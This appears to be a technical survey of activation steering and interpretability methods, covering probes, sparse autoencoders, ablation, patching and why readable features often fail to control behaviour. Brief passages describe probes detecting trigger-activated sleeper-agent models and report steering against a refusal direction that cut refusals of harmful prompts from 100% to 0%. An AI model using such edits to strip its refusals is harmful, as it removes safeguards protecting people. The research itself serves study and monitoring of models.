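# Which internal representations can be used to steer a model's behaviour

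## What makes an internal representation a causal handle

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, it computes a great many intermediate numbers, and anyone who has the model's weights can record all of them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what those numbers represent and how the network computes with them. Researchers in this field have trained simple classifiers to identify the sentiment of a sentence, the truth of a statement or the model's tendency to refuse a request from these numbers alone.

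Researchers can also change a model's internal activations while it runs. Sometimes this works as intended, as when strengthening the pattern that accompanies refusal makes a model refuse more. At other times the behaviour stays the same or the output becomes incoherent. A developer who wants to make a model more honest without retraining it therefore has to choose which of many thousands of readable patterns to change, and how easily a pattern can be read is only a limited guide to whether changing it will work.

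### How activations pass from layer to layer

Almost all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The list at one layer and one token position is an activation, with the symbol h. Each layer updates it by addition, in two steps:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

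h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, which transforms the activation at each position separately. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) unrolls these lines over all the layers. The activation at any layer then equals the token's original numbers plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every possible next token.

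Because each block adds its output to a running total, a vector added at layer 10 is still in the total at layer 20 unless a block in between cancels it. But every block after layer 10 also computes its output from the altered activation, so the final effect is the edit plus the changes it causes in those outputs.

A direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers in an activation. To measure how much of the pattern an activation contains, researchers multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the products. The result is called the projection. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode concepts as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features are approximately linear, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all are. The evidence supports the weak version.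 Barez and colleagues note that linear readers and steering along single directions have succeeded, but that some well-documented features need several dimensions or a curved surface.

The word "linear" can refer to several properties. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists three: a simple probe can recover the concept, adding a direction shifts the output, and activations are sums of such directions. A concept could have one of these properties and lack another. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) summarises 2024 work by Park and colleagues, who defined reading in the space of output words and steering in the space of contexts. They needed a specially constructed way of measuring angles to unify the two definitions.

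According to the superposition hypothesis, models encode many more features than an activation has dimensions. If so, the features' directions can be only nearly perpendicular, and pushing an activation along one of them slightly shifts its projection on many others.

### Probes, differences of means and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small model trained on activations h to predict a label, such as whether a sentence is positive. The linear form is ŷ = g(w·h + b), where w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and g is a function that turns the result into a prediction. The weights w define a direction in activation space. Probes tend to use anything that separates the labels, including properties that only correlate with the one of interest, and a powerful probe can succeed through its own computation. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 training the same kind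 of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A small difference means the probe's capacity may account for the result.

A difference of means takes even less machinery. One runs the model on two sets of texts, averages the activations in each set, and subtracts:

v = mean(h on set A) − mean(h on set B)

Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by subtracting the model's mean activation on prompts it complies with from its mean activation on prompts it refuses. The subtraction removes what the two sets share and keeps every difference between them, so if the refused prompts are also longer or ruder, the direction will include length and rudeness as well.

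Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a second, separately trained network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(Eh + b) (encoder)

ĥ = Dz + c (decoder)

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are lists of constants, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, weighted by λ, on the total size of the entries of z. The penalty drives most entries to zero. Newer variants enforce sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only the k largest entries. Each feature has two patterns, a row of E that detects it and a column of D that writes it back, and the two can differ. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that quite different dictionaries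 can reach similar scores on the training objective, so a good score does not show that the SAE has found the model's own units.

None of these procedures changes anything in the model. They propose directions, and it takes an intervention to find out what a direction does.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, h = (2, 1, 0), and a probe or a difference of means gives the direction v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. The projection of h onto v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2.

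Steering adds a multiple of the direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. With h = (2, 1, 0), v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and α = 2, the activation becomes (2, 1, 0) + (1.2, 0, 1.6) = (3.2, 1, 1.6), and its projection onto v rises from 1.2 to 3.2. The model then computes the rest of its output from the new activation.

Ablation removes the pattern. Subtracting 1.2 × v gives (1.28, 1, −0.96), whose projection on v is zero. Researchers often use the average value over many texts instead of zero, because zero can be an unusual value for the network. They ablate whole components, such as attention heads or SAE features, in the same way.

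Patching requires a second text. Suppose this text produces the activation (1, 4, 3) at the same place, with a projection of 3 along v. Patching the whole activation replaces (2, 1, 0) with (1, 4, 3). Patching only along v raises the projection from 1.2 to 3 and leaves the part perpendicular to v unchanged, which gives (3.08, 1, 1.44). The advantage of patching is that the model produced the patched value on some text, whereas a large α can move the activation to values that no text would produce. In each case the researcher compares some measure of the output, such as the score of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, with and without the edit.

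The example also shows how an edit can fail. A later block that depended only on the second number would receive 1 both before and after steering, however large α was.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

Neuroscientists have faced the same difficulty for decades. Recording from neurons shows what their activity predicts, but stimulating or silencing them tests what that activity does. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, adds that silencing a region can show that a behaviour depends on it, and stimulating the region can show that activity there is enough to produce the behaviour. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) explicitly draw the comparison with language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* and class activation patching as an intervention.

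Interpretability researchers often word their claims more strongly than their methods justify. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the evidence supported. This was a pilot study, and the figure depends on which kind of causal claim they assigned to verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", but the problem is easy to recognise. There are four claims to distinguish.

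The weakest claim is that an activation encodes a variable. There is good evidence for this if a probe predicts the variable on new texts and does clearly better than a probe trained on random labels. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. They took the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The resulting direction separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 99%, where chance is 50%. That is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring, which can work whether or not the direction drives the bad behaviour.

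A model can encode a variable without using it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of a rat looking for food in a maze: its brain may hold detailed, easily decodable information about the texture of the walls that makes no difference to its route. In a transformer, information that a block wrote for an earlier purpose may still be present in the residual stream. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the object tokens with high accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count. A search that starts from the most accurate probe can therefore miss the places where an edit would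 work.

To support the claim that the model uses a variable, the researcher has to remove or exchange the information and see the output change in a way that fits its content. The change has to fit the content because a representation can have effects without its information being used. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which has effects when it soaks up spilled milk but whose information about the streets is used only when someone navigates by it. Elazar and colleagues' "amnesic probing" ablates a probe's direction, as in the arithmetic above, and measures how much worse the model then performs. Patching instead inserts the value from a text where the variable differs, which should move the output towards what that text would call for. Erasure can damage neighbouring information, and with either test an unchanged output does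 not prove that the variable was unused, since the model may hold a second copy.

Because of that second copy, changing a variable in one place may not change the behaviour of interest, even if the model uses that variable. The change may also fail because the model uses the variable for something else. For example, a network can use the tense of a sentence to choose verb endings, but editing the tense may not make it more or less likely to help with a crime. Successful steering is also only weak evidence about how the model produces the behaviour when left alone, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, steering can act through pathways the model does not ordinarily use.

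To show that editing a representation changes a behaviour, researchers need to run the same prompts with and without that edit. They also need to compare it with edits of equal size in random directions, since any sufficiently large disturbance changes something. Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate the limits of such a result. If editing a layer raises the refusal rate, researchers can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the model's safeguards).

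Showing that a representation gives usable control over a behaviour takes more evidence than showing that it has a causal effect. An intervention that works on average may do nothing on some prompts and push the behaviour the wrong way on others. The strength that produces the effect may also damage the model's grammar or arithmetic. Researchers therefore need to test the intervention at several strengths and on prompts that weren't used to find the direction, and to check whether it changes behaviours it was supposed to leave alone. Later sections describe these tests in detail. Barez and colleagues state that identifying and causally validating an internal mechanism does not automatically give reliable control of the behaviour.

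### The definition

A representation is a causal handle if deliberately changing it shifts a chosen behaviour predictably and in the intended direction, without causing broad damage. This definition leaves four things to be specified, and a claim that a representation is a causal handle is incomplete unless it specifies all of them.

A claim that a representation is a causal handle should specify the behaviour, the layer, the strength and the range of inputs. The behaviour matters because a direction that changes refusal may have no effect on honesty. The layer matters because directions can change from one layer to the next, and Arditi and colleagues had to search over layers and token positions to find where their refusal vector worked best. Strength matters because effects do not simply scale with it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*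 reports roughly linear effects for multipliers between −1 and 1, which taper off at larger magnitudes. Finally, a handle works over a particular range of inputs. A hypothetical claim that specifies all four, unlike "this is the honesty direction", is "Adding this vector at layer 15, at strengths from 0.5 to 1, lowers the rate of false answers to factual questions in English."

The definition doesn't require a handle to be a variable that the model itself uses to compute, and researchers disagree about how strict the standard should be. Nanda and colleagues, arguing for "pragmatic interpretability" in 2025, would judge methods by their results on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on such a task can depend on a shortcut that works only on the test prompts, and that someone who does not know why a handle works cannot say when it will stop working. They accept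 that steering finds a "control handle" but deny that this alone shows a causal variable inside the model. The practical standard seems the right place to start when choosing what to steer, because a developer first needs an edit that works. The objection matters more when the model meets prompts unlike those in the test, as it normally will when steering is used as a safety measure.

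## Variables that can be read but do not move behaviour

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) gives evidence that a network can hold information it does not use. The researchers trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some networks, they kept only examples whose main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy (chance is 50%), compared with 82.9% for networks trained on an equal amount of text with mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that every network started with. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, both figures fell to about 63%. In an artificial task, a probe could also detect a letter that the researchers had inserted at random into strings of other letters,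 although it had no bearing on the answer.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied the erasure test described in the previous section to the last layer of BERT, an early language model. The test deletes the directions a linear probe uses to detect some property, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats this until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but deleting that information barely changed BERT's word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), the probe reached 92% accuracy, and deletion cut word prediction from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so most of the damage came from losing the grammatical information.

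The random control matters because deleting many directions does damage whatever they encode. Deleting the labels for grammatical relations such as subject and object removed 738 directions and reduced word prediction accuracy to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions already reduced it to 12.3%. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion. Six is a small sample, and they suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Even so, a good probe score was clearly a poor guide to which properties word prediction depended on in the last layer.

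### A distinction that did not change risk-taking

In a more recent paper, *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested steering directly. They studied what economists call the realization effect: people tend to take more risk after losing money on an investment they still hold (a paper loss), and less after selling it and settling the loss (a realized loss). They first looked for this effect in the answers of 25 language models. The models reacted to how a prompt described earlier gains and losses, but not as people do. For example, their wagers went up after larger realized losses.

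Walsh and Barkett then asked whether a model represents the distinction. They wrote matched pairs of prompts, one with an open outcome and one with a settled outcome, and recorded the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. From 756 pairs, they computed a direction at layer 18 as the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of prompt. On another 756 pairs, the settled prompt projected further along this direction than its partner 91% of the time. On 324 pairs that also asked for a decision about money, it did so 81% of the time, and the average gap between the two prompts was a third as large. The settled prompt also projected further in 35 of 40 pairs written by a different model, DeepSeek.

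In the decision prompts, Gemma had to name a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level between 1 and 5. It wagered 84 francs more for each standard deviation increase in a prompt's projection. That difference shrank to 5 francs, well within noise, once Walsh and Barkett controlled for the subject of the prompt, the amounts involved and similar features. Comparing the two prompts in a pair removes most of these influences. If the direction drove risk-taking, pairs with a bigger difference in projection should have shown a bigger difference in behaviour. The correlation between the two differences was 0.072 for wagers and 0.001 for risk levels.

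The steering test added the direction, scaled to length 1, at the last token position, using five strengths. Positive strengths push towards "settled" and negative ones towards "open". Of the 648 prompts run at each strength, between 473 and 483 gave valid answers to compare with the unsteered ones.

| Strength | Mean change in wager (francs) | Mean change in risk level (1 to 5) | Median change in both |
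|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.8 | +0.094 | 0 |
| +50 | +7.2 | +0.013 | 0 |
| +75 | +8.2 | −0.025 | 0 |
| +100 | +15.2 | −0.050 | 0 |
| +150 | +12.8 | −0.080 | 0 |

Wagers rose slightly when the researchers steered at either +50 or −50. If the direction controlled wagers, they should have risen at one setting and fallen at the other.

The result for risk levels is less clear. Their mean change falls at every step as steering strength rises from −50 to +150, as it would if there were a small real effect. The median change is zero, but it would be zero even if steering changed almost half the answers. Walsh and Barkett give no confidence intervals, so the trend could also be noise. If it is real, it amounts to 0.17 points on a five-point scale, which would be very little control for such a wide range of strengths.

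They also checked whether steering could change an easier judgement, in which Gemma had to label each scenario "realized" or "paper". It chose "realized" in 14.0% of cases without steering, 19.8% at +100 and 12.0% at −100. Steering moved the labels slightly the right way, but accuracy stayed close to 50% throughout. The check was rough because it used a different direction, computed from all the recorded pairs, and some prompts contained the instruction twice.

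Without steering, Gemma recognised only about 17% of the settled scenarios when asked directly, although the layer-18 direction ordered most pairs correctly. If the model cannot use the distinction to answer a question about it, it is not surprising that the distinction does not affect its bets. Walsh and Barkett similarly suggest that the direction tracks the meaning of the scenario, but the computation that produces the numbers relies on other things, such as default answers and amounts mentioned in the prompt. They tested only one layer and one token position, so they limit the null result to that configuration.

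### When the method produces the zero

Many models write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning, before they answer. If a probe can predict the final answer early in that text, this does not by itself show that the model has already decided, but sometimes there is also causal evidence that it has. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that difference-of-means directions could be used to read the answer from activations before the reasoning began, and that steering along the same directions made the model change its answer.

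Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that an answer probe may instead be picking up the word the model is about to write. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and probed its activations just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted the upcoming name with 96.6% accuracy, while a probe for the final answer reached only 22.1%, barely above the 18.6% expected by chance. The result did not hold in Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with a different kind of probe, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next option to be mentioned.

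Han and colleagues then tried to steer the model by pushing layer-20 activations in whatever direction most increased the probe's score for a chosen candidate. The push was 0.4 times as long as the activation. They had specified in advance, as a check, that applying the push at the point where the model writes its answer should change the answer. The answer changed in none of 400 cases.

Han and colleagues drew no conclusion from this result about whether the answer direction is inert. The check was meant to show that their method could change an answer at all, and if it could not do so at the most favourable point, its failure elsewhere would be uninformative. The edit did affect the model, since at other positions it changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases.

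After this failure, they ran an exploratory experiment with a much blunter edit. Just before the model named candidate B, they replaced the entire layer-20 activation with one from just before it named candidate C elsewhere in the same text. The model then named C in 70.0% of 397 cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position and 0.3% when it was random noise of matched size. When the replacement came from another mention of B, the model almost always still named B. The swap's effect therefore came from the candidate's identity, not from general disruption.

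The final answer, however, changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no edit. An edit can therefore have a large effect on what the model writes next while barely changing its conclusion. The 70% is not surprising, because an activation just before a name has to contain whatever the model needs to write that name. Han and colleagues do not treat the 0.5% as proof that the answer is insensitive to the swap, because they had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

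A null result can also come from a mistake in the code. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) used a toy network whose true features are known because Bal designed the inputs. The network compresses 32 input features into eight numbers and is trained to reconstruct them. After training, it represents 22 of the 32 well. Bal trained SAEs on the eight numbers and paired each true feature with the SAE feature whose decoder direction was closest by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A pair counted as a match if its cosine similarity, ignoring the sign, was at least 0.90.

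Ignoring a feature's sign is reasonable when matching features but a mistake when steering. Bal's first steering code always pushed in the positive direction. In one test, the SAE feature pointed the opposite way from the true one, so the push drove the output below zero. The network's last step sets negative values to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0. After Bal corrected the sign, the effect was positive.

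Correcting the error also revealed SAE features that respond to steering but not to ablation. The toy network had stored some pairs of true features in opposite directions on the same line. Suppose feature A is at +1 and feature B is at −1. The SAE learns a single feature for the line, pointing towards +1. When B is present, the encoder computes ReLU(−1) = 0, so the SAE feature is already off and ablating it changes nothing. But adding −1 times the decoder direction switches B on. For one such pair, steering this way raised B's output 310 times as much as it moved the other features on average, while ablation had no effect.

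In the better of two SAEs, all 22 true features had a match, but two of the matched SAE features never became active when their true feature was present. In a deliberately poor SAE, three of the 18 matched features never did. The 77% figure in Bal's abstract comes from an earlier run and includes pairs below the 0.90 threshold. Bal also tried the procedure on GPT-2 small, a real language model, with a looser threshold of 0.5. Only seven of 83 concepts had a match, and one of the seven matched SAE features never became active, so there is too little data to estimate how common the problem is.

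### Features that tracked a number

A feature may also track the symbol for a trait rather than the trait itself. One developer fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B, another small Google model, on prompts containing personality scores, such as "N=0.90" for high neuroticism, and replies written to match. Several SAE features at the position of the number were positively correlated with its value, at up to about 0.9. Steering them had little or no reliable effect on the personality of the replies.

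The developer then took the difference of means between anxious and calm prompts. Adding this direction did make replies more neurotic, as rated by an independent judge. When the direction was written as a sum of SAE features, 11 of its 32 largest components were features that distinguished anxious text from calm text, and none were among the best number-tracking features.

The natural interpretation is that the first set of features encoded a numeral, which the model would still have had to translate into a way of writing. But the developer also found that, over 90 replies at ten settings, the neuroticism score in the prompt had a correlation of −0.015 with the neuroticism of the reply. The number did not control the trait in that sample, so there is no reason to expect a feature that encodes the number to control it.

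This was an informal study of one fine-tuned model, and the separation did not appear for every behaviour. For refusal, 13 of the top 32 features for detecting harmful prompts were also among the top 32 for steering, and pushing against the direction reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 0%.

### What a null result can mean

When steering a variable doesn't change behaviour, the model may not use the variable, or the task may not depend on it. But the researcher may have chosen the wrong direction, sign, layer or token position, steered too weakly, or made a mistake in the code. Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they silence a group of neurons and the animal's choices stay the same.

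Researchers can check whether the task depends on the variable by changing it in the prompt and seeing whether the behaviour changes. This is the easiest check because it requires no access to activations. Changing the neuroticism score did not change the behaviour, so no choice of layer or strength would have made its features good controls.

Even when a probe detects a variable perfectly, the direction used to steer the model is often the wrong one. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated these questions from ones about real things without error. Yet adding the difference of means made the model refuse less often and invent more answers, and amplifying an SAE feature for unfamiliar names by up to 50 times did not change how often it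 refused.

Galeone and colleagues had more success with a direction built from the model's output weights for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", rotated 15 degrees towards the weights for refusal words such as "cannot". On new questions about plausible-sounding invented things, refusals rose from 13% to 60%, while the model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things. The behaviour could therefore be steered, but they might have concluded otherwise if they had tried only the difference of means and the SAE feature.

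No standard method for finding directions avoids this problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, probes trained by logistic regression seem to detect better and differences of means seem to steer better. It notes that the pattern may not be real, because the evidence comes from different models, behaviours and measures. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports the opposite for conflicting instructions. A variant of the difference of means separated the cases best, but it scored only 0.156 when used for steering and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four logistic-regression probes, each trained on a different kind of conflict, scored above 0.65 in six of eight steering tests. The next section describes a theorem on why recorded activations alone cannot settle which direction will work.

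Layer, position and strength take more work to rule out, and few researchers do it thoroughly. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) is an exception. Liu studied medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually gets right but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe could distinguish these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, only modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common kind. Liu then tried 29 steering set-ups on up to 1,273 questions, with different strengths, single and multiple layers, vectors taken from the end of the prompt or the end of the answer, and up to five directions at once. None reliably improved accuracy. The main method changed it by −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4).

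The same code did steer refusal, so it worked. It also changed between 38% and 56% of the medical answers in the runs Liu examined in detail, so the steering was strong enough to have an effect. But the changes did not make the answers better, and for some directions they did more harm than good. The error direction does affect the answers, since deleting it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting random directions made almost no difference. Liu suspects that it overlaps with activity the model needs to reason correctly.

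The studies differ a good deal in how many explanations they dealt with.

| Null result | Ruled out or made unlikely | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase boundaries in BERT (Elazar and colleagues) | Incomplete removal of what a linear probe can read | Use in earlier layers; information in a nonlinear form |
| Paper and realized outcomes (Walsh and Barkett) | Wrong sign; an edit that does nothing at all | Unused variable; wrong direction, layer or position; weak push; a task that does not depend on the variable |
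| Answers in a chain of thought (Han and colleagues) | An edit that never reaches the model | Everything else |
| SAE features in a toy network (Bal) | Unused variable, since the true features affect the output by design; wrong sign, after the correction | How often the same failures occur in language models |
| Features tracking a personality score | A trait that no direction can move | Whether the model uses the score anywhere |
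| Invented names (Galeone and colleagues) | A behaviour that cannot be steered; the failed directions were the wrong ones | Why those directions failed |
| Errors after long reasoning (Liu) | Faulty code; a single bad layer or position; weak push; too few directions | A better direction; an edit that is not a fixed linear push |

Walsh and Barkett argue that the push was not merely too weak, because a negative push should then at least have reversed the sign of the effect. But a push too weak to produce a visible effect would not produce a visible reversal either, and they tried no negative strength beyond −50 in the test of wagers and risk levels.

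None of these steering experiments shows that a model does not use a variable. Even Liu's supports only the claim that fixed linear pushes of the kinds tested do not correct the errors. When Liu trained a small nonlinear network to edit the same activations, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, so the failure was partly due to the form of the edit. A developer with an equally well-tested null result has good reason to drop that direction and method, but not yet to give up on changing the behaviour.

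## Why correlation does not predict the effect of an intervention

Even a record of a model's activations and outputs on every text it will ever process might not be enough to predict the effect of changing one activation. The record shows how the output changes when activations vary in the usual ways, but an intervention can change them in ways that no text does.

Take an activation with only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, which are equal on every natural input. Suppose the output is

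F = 2·h₂ + k·(h₁ − h₂)

where k is a constant that depends on the model's weights. On natural inputs h₁ − h₂ is zero, so the output is simply 2·h₂. An input with h₁ = h₂ = 3 gives an output of 6 whether k is 0, 2 or −50. More recordings would not help anyone to find k, because the data look the same for every value of it. But the effect of a push depends on k:

| | Raise h₁ by 1 | Raise h₂ by 1 | Raise both by 1 |
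|---|---|---|---|
| Any k | k | 2 − k | 2 |
| k = 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| k = 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| k = −3 | −3 | 5 | 2 |

A probe that predicts the output from h₁ makes no errors on natural inputs, and its slope is 2. This suggests that raising h₁ alone by one unit will raise the output by 2, which is true only if k = 2. If k = 0, raising h₁ has no effect, and if k = −3, it lowers the output by 3. Raising both numbers by one unit always raises the output by 2, because they also vary together in natural inputs.

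The case k = 0 has a simple counterpart in real models. The activations inside an MLP block affect the rest of the network only through multiplication by a fixed matrix. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out that some directions in these activations can distinguish one input from another even though the matrix maps them to zero, so they have no effect downstream.

### Intervention attribution and the probe's prediction

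In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) state this problem in general terms. They compare two predictions of an edit's effect, one from the model's gradient and one from a linear probe.

In their notation, H is the activation, which here covers every token position after the first, and F(H) is the output, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The intervention replaces H with H + Δ(H), where Δ(H) is the edit. For steering, Δ is the same on every prompt, while for ablation it depends on how much of the feature is present. Each entry of the gradient ∇F(H) is the rate at which the output changes as the corresponding number in H rises. In the two-number example, the gradient is (k, 2 − k).

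The intervention attribution is the average, over prompts, of the edit times the gradient:

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

E stands for the average, and the dot is the same product as in a projection. For a push of one unit on h₁, the edit is (1, 0) and α = 1 × k + 0 × (2 − k) = k, which is the true effect. In general α is only a first-order estimate, because it is calculated as if the output kept changing at its initial rate throughout the edit.

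The probe's prediction starts from a score S = d · H, the projection of the activation onto some direction d. The probe fits a slope

β = cov(S, F) / var(S)

where cov(S, F) is the covariance, a measure of how far S and F rise and fall together, and var(S) is the variance of S. If ū is the average edit, the edit moves the score by d · ū, and the probe implies that the output will change by

ρ(Δ) = β (d · ū)

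With d = (1, 0), a push on h₁ has ρ = 2 and α = k. The comparison also covers simpler statistics. For a given feature and output, a correlation is the same slope on a different scale, and the difference between two group means is too when the output has only two values.

### What recorded activations leave open

Proposition 1 in the paper generalises the two-number example. Let V be the set of all directions that one can build from differences between natural activations. In the example, V is the line through (1, 1). Now choose any list of numbers ζ perpendicular to V and any natural activation x₁, and define a second output function:

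F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

If x is a natural activation, x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero. F and F_ζ therefore agree on every natural activation and produce identical correlations, rank tests and probes. But the gradient of F_ζ is the gradient of F plus ζ everywhere, so the attribution changes by ū · ζ. If any part of the average edit lies outside V, the attribution can take any value, positive or negative, depending on ζ. In the example, the added term is k·(h₁ − h₂), with ζ = (k, −k).

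The result applies to every statistic that uses only recorded activations and outputs. It makes some of the failures in the previous section less surprising. For example, Galeone and colleagues had a perfect detector of invented names but could not turn it into a working steering direction with a difference of means. More prompts help only if they make the activations vary in new directions.

Proposition 1 assumes that the researcher knows almost nothing about F beyond the recordings. Someone with the model's weights can still learn the effect of an edit by computing the gradient directly. The proposition does not guarantee that the recordings predict the effect of edits that stay inside V, since a finite set of prompts leaves gaps between the recorded points.

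In the main experiments by Guo and colleagues, the typical steering edit had more than 99.9% of its length outside V. Much of this must come from the small groups of prompts used to define V. Prompts were grouped by task, answer and length, and each group had at most eleven, so V had at most ten dimensions, in activations with between 768 and 4,096 numbers at each position. The figure does not measure how far the edits would leave the full range of natural activations.

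### Three reasons the two predictions differ

Theorem 1 splits the gap between ρ and α into three parts. It needs two more symbols. The first is γ, the average gradient. The second is v, the change in the whole activation that normally accompanies the edit's change in the score:

v = (d · ū) cov(H, S) / var(S)

In the example, raising h₁ by one unit gives ū = (1, 0). But on natural inputs h₂ rises whenever h₁ does, so v = (1, 1). For a probe with a single score, the theorem then amounts to

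ρ − α = (ρ − v·γ) + (v·γ − ū·γ) − (α − ū·γ)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation always holds. It is useful because each bracket measures a different mistake, and gradients make all three computable.

The first bracket, the Stein residual, is the slope that the probe fits across prompts minus the model's average sensitivity at those prompts. Suppose an activation is a single number that is −1 or 1, equally often, and the output is its cube. A straight line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the gradient is 3 at both of them. For a push of one unit, ρ = 1 and α = 3, so the residual is −2. The residual is zero if the output is a linear function of the activation, or if the activations follow a normal distribution that varies in every direction. SAE features are zero on most tokens, so their distribution is far from normal. A curved output can then easily produce a residual,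 as with a log-probability that levels off as the answer's probability approaches 1.

The second bracket, the omitted-variable term, comes from the difference between what usually changes along with the score and what the edit changes. In the two-number example, it accounts for the whole gap, 2 − k. The same error occurs in regressions that leave out a relevant variable and attribute its effect to a correlated one. The term is zero when v equals ū, or when the difference between them has no effect on the output.

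With SAEs, the omitted-variable term often comes from token positions. Suppose a probe reads only the last token, while an ablation removes a feature at every token in the prompt. If the feature is never active at the last token, the ablation doesn't change the probe's score and ρ is zero, even if the ablation changes the output a lot.

Neuroscientists who decode brain scans similarly distinguish a classifier's weights from the pattern of activity behind them. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* makes this distinction, following earlier work by Haufe and colleagues. Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data gives the pattern, just as multiplying d by the covariance gives v. But a pattern of things that vary together does not show which of them drives the output, so the theorem also needs γ.

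The third bracket is the edit-gradient covariance. It is nonzero when the edit tends to be larger, or tends to be smaller, on prompts where the model is more sensitive to it. Steering makes the same edit on every prompt, so its covariance is zero. When a rarely active feature is ablated, the covariance can be most of the effect. Suppose a feature has strength 10 on one prompt in ten and is off on the rest, and the output rises by 1 per unit of the feature on that one prompt and by 0 elsewhere. The average attribution of ablating it is −10/10 = −1. Multiplying the average edit, −1, by the average gradient, 0.1, gives only −0.1, and the covariance is the remaining −0.9. In the experiments below, the covariance was larger than the product of the averages for 17% to 52% of ablated features, depending on the model.

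The theorem measures the probe's error against α, which is itself an estimate, and the probe is sometimes closer to the true effect. In one of the paper's examples, an activation x is 0 or 2, equally often, and the output is x²/4. Ablating x to zero lowers the output by either 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. The probe predicts exactly −0.5, while the attribution is −1 because the gradient at x = 2 is steeper than the average slope between 0 and 2. Only experiments can show which prediction is better in a language model.

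### Tests on four language models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with one SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks had short answers: capitals (in two formats), languages, birthplaces, occupations, antonyms, last letters of words, addition, subtraction, completing a pattern from examples, and identifying which of two people receives an object. They selected candidate features on 7,063 prompts with a statistical importance score called FDFI, which uses only recorded activations and outputs. They ran the main comparisons on another 1,755 prompts. They grouped prompts by answer and length. A probe fitted to all of a task's prompts together would mostly have picked up differences between answers and lengths.

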